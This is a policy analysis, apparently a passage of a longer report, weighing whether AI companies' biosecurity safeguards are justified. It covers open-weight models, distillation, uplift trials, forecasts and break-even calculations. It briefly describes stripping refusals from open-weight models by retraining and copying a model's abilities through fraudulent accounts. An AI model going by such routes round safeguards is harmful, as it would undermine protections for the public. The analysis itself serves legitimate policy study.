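*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) described a system of voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials. The White House accord followed later in September. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could check whether a company's biological safeguards work as it claims, but the accord lets each company choose its safeguards.

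### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only if the developer runs the model itself. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without classifiers or account checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers of the most capable open-weight models still have duties under EU law, but they cannot recall a copy or ban the person using it.

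The important precautions therefore have to come before release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to reverse than a trained refusal, although a user with the right documents can restore some of the missing information.

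Strict safeguards on one company's model may also fail to keep its abilities from spreading to other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says Alibaba, which has published many open-weight models, used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, and it has not shown that any copied model gives useful help with a weapon. But if its results are right, blocking biology questions will not be enough to keep dangerous biological abilities out of models that anyone can download.

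## Are the safeguards justified while measured uplift is low?

The largest laboratory trial found that AI gave novices little help, yet AI companies keep strict biological safeguards on their models. A critic could reasonably say the companies are guarding against a danger nobody has demonstrated. A supporter could answer that the trial used models from mid-2025, and that in several computer-based trials, people using AI did much better than people without it.

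*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which does not recommend specific policies.

### How much evidence to demand

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate biological risk. They found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. The one that reported clear potential for such help had not compared AI with the internet. Of the other three, the RAND and OpenAI trials found no significant gain, and Anthropic reported a "minor" one without full details. Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information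 is only an early step in an attack, and that researchers should study the whole chain from intention to release. But they wrote that dismissing the risk altogether "would be irresponsible". All four studies tested models that are now more than two years old.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry about the opposite mistake, waiting too long for evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, among others, had called for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted highly committal policies, and the investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and they point out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful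 flights before it exploded in 1986.

They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules about how developers work, such as requirements to assess risks and report incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. A biology filter limits what a model will do, so this argument supports a law requiring uplift trials much better than a law requiring filters. It doesn't settle what a company should do voluntarily. Casper and Bommasani disagreed about regulation, but both co-wrote the review with Peppin, so they could agree about what the studies had shown.

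### Reasons to act early

Trial results lag behind the newest models. Active Site published its results six months after finishing its laboratory work in August 2025, and Bengio and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies also went out of date quickly. But if every low result is out of date when it appears, no trial can count against the safeguards.

The lag does not show that current models help much more, either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that forecasters who had seen Active Site's results expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, up from 5%, and 11% in 2030. But forecasters have also greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes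 a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The lag is a good reason to run another trial and to remain unsure until then how much current models help.

Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic's first filter for Fable 5 blocked almost all of biology, and narrowing it took two months. A company that started work only after a trial had found a large uplift might have to choose between a crude filter and none. This is a strong argument for building filters early, but a weaker one for switching them on early. A company could keep a tested filter in reserve, as the US government could have kept its swine flu vaccine in 1976, and switch it on far faster than a government could vaccinate a country. The best reason to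 switch a filter on sooner is that the company can learn which harmless questions it blocks by using it on real ones.

The argument from irreversibility, which Bengio and colleagues stress, applies mainly to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. A company that runs the model on its own computers cannot take back help it has already given, and someone might steal the weights, but it can correct mistakes much more easily because it can change the filter at any time.

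Finally, the possible loss is enormous. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to convert test results into a yearly risk. His model starts with the number of people who have some relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

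Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated the additional harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure ran from 0.15% to 13%, and the experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.6%.

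These forecasts are conditional, and no published trial has found an uplift that large in the laboratory. The size of the loss is also not evidence of how likely it is, so supporters still need an independent reason to think that AI adds more than a negligible risk. The large gains in trials done at a computer are one such reason, but they are not conclusive.

### Reasons for doubt

The case for safeguards can become impossible to refute. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not clearly rule out a danger, and no finite set of tests can rule one out completely. If a trial finds little uplift, supporters can say the participants used the model badly or the next model will be better. If no attack happens, they can say the safeguards worked. Each reply may be true, but somebody who accepts all of them in advance is no longer testing whether the safeguards are justified.

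This objection is to how people defend the policy, and they could defend it better. A trial with safeguards off can find a large or small uplift, whatever happens outside it. Many of Parry's forecasters did change their minds. Of the 65 who took part in both rounds, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the Active Site result, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

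A more practical objection is that safeguards can harm legitimate research. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the abilities that could help an attacker are also useful in medical research, so it is hard to restrict misuse without hampering that research. Narrower filters and trusted access reduce the damage, but nobody has published an estimate of the research still lost, so it is easy to leave out of the calculation. Like the benefit of a successful safeguard, this harm can go unnoticed by the people it affects, who will never know that a filter helped delay their treatment.

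Vetting can miss insiders, whom *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* singles out because their legitimate access can get them past identity checks and monitoring. Someone like the army scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters might well have qualified for trusted access to an AI model.

Critics also point out that AI companies gain from the alarm. It brings them publicity, and expensive safety requirements or limits on open models could hold back smaller competitors. Other companies gain from reassurance. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and report that five of Bommasani's sixteen co-authors had business ties that their article did not name. The review by Peppin and colleagues lists authors from Cohere and Mistral, which sell AI models.

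### Open models and other defences

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, supports restrictions on biological questions but expects them to work only for a while. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that open models keep improving, so companies will not always be able to keep this information from people. Refusals therefore "buy time", which governments should use to build better defences, such as early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and protective equipment. Barak worries about a few people controlling the best AI, so he wants narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks.

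In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. A filter on a closed model can withhold only the help that an attacker could not get from an open model. As long as closed models keep improving, there is new help to withhold. But once an open model offers all the advice an attacker needs, a better closed model adds little danger, so filtering it prevents little harm.

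Any company can use this reasoning to say that its model adds little to what competitors already offer. If all companies remove their safeguards for that reason, total risk may rise a lot. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about open releases, whose small additions to risk can accumulate.

DNA synthesis screening would work whichever AI model an attacker used, because companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the requested sequence before filling the order. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA companies to screen orders. The experts therefore expected the two measures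 together to remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but the published summary does not give separate figures for each.

Another gap is that chatbot filters, however strict, don't cover specialised biological tools, which are AI models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to pay more attention to these tools than to general chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Most of the tools require expertise, which still limits who can use them.

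Al Mauroni, who writes about defence against biological and chemical weapons, doubts that the problem deserves this much attention. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he accepts that an unrestricted model could help someone handle, grow and store a pathogen. But he argues that the person would still have to obtain the right strain and spread it effectively, and that an angry loner could much more easily buy a gun. Mauroni would rather spend money on natural pandemics, laboratory security and intelligence about groups that want such weapons.

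He is probably right that few people would try and that several barriers would remain. That keeps the risk small, but it does not necessarily make AI's proportional effect on the risk any smaller. If an attack requires several independent steps, doubling the chance of success at one step doubles the chance that the attack succeeds. The increase is smaller if most people who can manage the other steps already have the laboratory skills. Also, AI companies pay for the filters, so money for laboratory security does not have to come from the filter budget.

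### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from those attributed to a source. Suppose that safeguards cost $200 million a year and that a biological catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Suppose also that the safeguards would stop 20% of the catastrophes that AI would otherwise add. Their expected benefit is then $200 billion multiplied by the yearly probability that AI adds, so they pay for themselves if

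added risk > $200 million / (20% × $1 trillion) = 0.1% a year.

If the risk without AI is 0.05% a year and grows in proportion to uplift, an uplift of 1.4 raises it to 0.07%. That increase of 0.02 percentage points is too small for the safeguards to pass the test. An uplift of 4 raises the risk to 0.2%, and the increase of 0.15 points is large enough. Uplifts of 1.4 and 4 are close to the central estimates from the Active Site trial and from Zhang and colleagues' computer tests, respectively, although the two studies measured different things.

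The last column of the table shows the case where attackers can get most of the same help from open models, so the safeguards stop only 2% of the added catastrophes. The threshold then rises to 1%.

| Yearly risk without AI | Uplift | Risk that AI adds | Worth it at 20% effectiveness? | Worth it at 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4 | 0.02% | No | No |
| 0.05% | 4 | 0.15% | Yes | No |
| 0.3% | 1.4 | 0.12% | Barely | No |
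| 0.3% | 4 | 0.9% | Yes | No |

The higher baseline of 0.3% is the median from both forecasting surveys. It is probably too high for this purpose because it includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, but it illustrates how much the result depends on the baseline. The safeguards are justified only if uplift is above 3 with a baseline of 0.05%, or above about 1.3 with a baseline of 0.3%. Active Site's 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, is entirely below the first threshold but includes the second. Two people could therefore accept that trial completely and still disagree about the safeguards if they disagree about how often people would attempt an attack and succeed without AI.

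Risk may also grow more slowly than uplift. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. That fivefold uplift in the laboratory only slightly more than doubled their median estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a fivefold uplift doubled a baseline risk of 0.05%, AI would add 0.05 percentage points and the safeguards would not be justified.

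Uncertainty about uplift strengthens the case for safeguards, because the cost-loss rule uses the average risk across all the possibilities. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that a new model's uplift is 1.4 and a 20% chance that it is 10. With a baseline of 0.05%, the average added risk is (0.8 × 0.02%) + (0.2 × 0.45%), or about 0.106%. The safeguards would then be barely worth having, even though the uplift is probably low.

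The $200 million cost excludes the value of the research that the filters prevent. If that research were worth another $800 million a year, the threshold would rise to 0.5%, and even an uplift of 4 would not justify the safeguards at the lower baseline. Effective DNA screening would also raise the threshold. If screening stopped half of the added attacks even without the filters, the filters would prevent half as many attacks, and the threshold would double from 0.1% to 0.2%.

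Narrow filters on the leading closed models are easier to justify than the broad block Anthropic first put on Fable 5. They hinder researchers less, and the uplift from current models is uncertain enough that a fairly small chance of a large effect matters. The case for them would weaken considerably if open models caught up.

### Ways to keep the policy testable

A company can make its policy testable by publishing, before a trial, which results would lead it to strengthen or relax its safeguards. Outsiders often don't know this at present. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' thresholds differ substantially and often depend on private tests. They tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm, the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They could do this roughly for hacking,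 but found the evidence on biology too limited to support a number.

A company could still publish a provisional number and the reasoning behind it. Using the break-even uplift of 3 from the example, its rule might look like this:

| Result of a trial with safeguards off | Response |
|---|---|
| Uplift clearly above 3 | Keep the safeguards and look for gaps |
| Too uncertain to tell | Keep them for six months and run a larger trial |
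| Clearly below 3 for novices and trained biologists, on a current model | Relax them for the tasks tested |

Anthropic should commit to the last row as firmly as to the first. In 2025 it said only that it might loosen the safeguards on Opus 4 if the model turned out to be below its threshold, and it is hard to hold the company to that.

Trials with safeguards off would have to continue as models improve. Each should report results separately for different users and tasks, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends, because a lone novice and an organised group face different obstacles. A state laboratory may gain little relative to what it can already do, but even a small gain could matter given its resources. The tasks will still have to be harmless substitutes, partly because studying real weapons work could break national laws or international treaties, as Bengio and colleagues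 warn.

The same trial could include another group that uses the model with its safeguards on. The difference between the two groups with AI would measure what the safeguards prevent, at least on tasks that the filters treat as dangerous. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) shows why this comparison matters. It tested extra safeguards added to AI systems for biology. In two set-ups using a Claude Opus model, the model provider's own behaviour accounted for the apparent separation of dangerous requests from harmless ones. The extra safeguards did not help, changing the results by −4.3 and 0.0 points. Someone who looked only at the final answers would have credited them with the separation.

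Review dates would stop a precaution from continuing just because nobody wants to be blamed for ending it. The 1976 vaccination plan had no review dates. An AI company could review each safeguard every six months and whenever it releases a much more capable model. Somebody outside the team that built the safeguard should argue for relaxing it.

Companies also need better records of what the safeguards catch. Anthropic's five disrupted cases were the notable ones, so they are little help in estimating how often dangerous requests occur. Independent biologists could examine a random sample of blocked requests. If they examined 3,000 and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 blocked requests was dangerous. In a month with a million blocked requests, that would still leave up to about 1,000 that might be dangerous, so ruling out rare attempts would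 require a much larger sample.

The same records should include wrongly refused requests and how much time researchers lost, if they are willing to say. Companies have little reason to collect unflattering evidence voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used in court. They therefore want governments to require risk assessments and incident reports, and to publish redacted versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises areas of agreement among AI researchers, also calls on governments to help set up reporting by leading developers.

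Users can remove the safeguards from open models, so these models offer a comparison with protected ones. The absence of attacks by people using them is weak evidence that safeguards are unnecessary, since attacks are rare and nobody can count the attempts. Open models are also somewhat less capable than closed ones, which may be the only reason they look safe. A more informative test would give one group the best open model and another group the best closed model, both with their safeguards removed. If the groups did equally well, the closed model's safeguards would be withholding little that people couldn't get from the open model. If the closed model helped much more, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much protection its safeguards could provide until open models caught up.

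### Warnings that survive a quiet year

"AI will cause a biological attack within three years" is a poor warning. If nothing happens, critics will call it false and supporters will say that it was heeded. A better version states the condition, the probability and what would change the forecaster's mind. With the illustrative figures, it might read:

> We estimate that the yearly risk of a $1 trillion biological catastrophe would rise from 0.05% to 0.2% if companies offered this model without biological safeguards and nothing else changed. With the safeguards, we expect it to rise to about 0.17%. Either way, there will very probably be no such catastrophe next year. We will lower these estimates if the trial due in June finds an uplift below 3.

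The condition and the number are in the same sentence, which makes it harder to quote one without the other. The CDC also stated the condition behind its Ebola projection, but people remembered the forecast of 1.4 million cases better than the assumption of no further action.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether AI adds risk, because a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year either way. Suppose an observer is 50% sure that AI adds the stated risk, and otherwise thinks that it adds none. A quiet year is 99.83% likely if the warning is right and 99.95% likely if it is wrong, so the observer should afterwards be 49.97% sure. Even after twenty quiet years, the observer should still be about 49% sure. The company cannot cite those years as evidence that its safeguards worked, because each year would have been 99.8% likely to pass without a catastrophe even if there were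 no safeguards. A catastrophe would raise the observer's confidence to about 77%, before anyone knew whether the attacker had used AI. The trial in June could change the observer's confidence much more than a quiet year would.

Forecasters should revisit a conditional warning when its condition is met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk for 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI had already done so, but in the later survey by Parry and colleagues the median forecast for the same year was 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The groups were not identical, and some respondents may not have known about the test result. Still, the gap suggests that the earlier experts gave too much weight to a high score on a written test when estimating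 epidemic risk.
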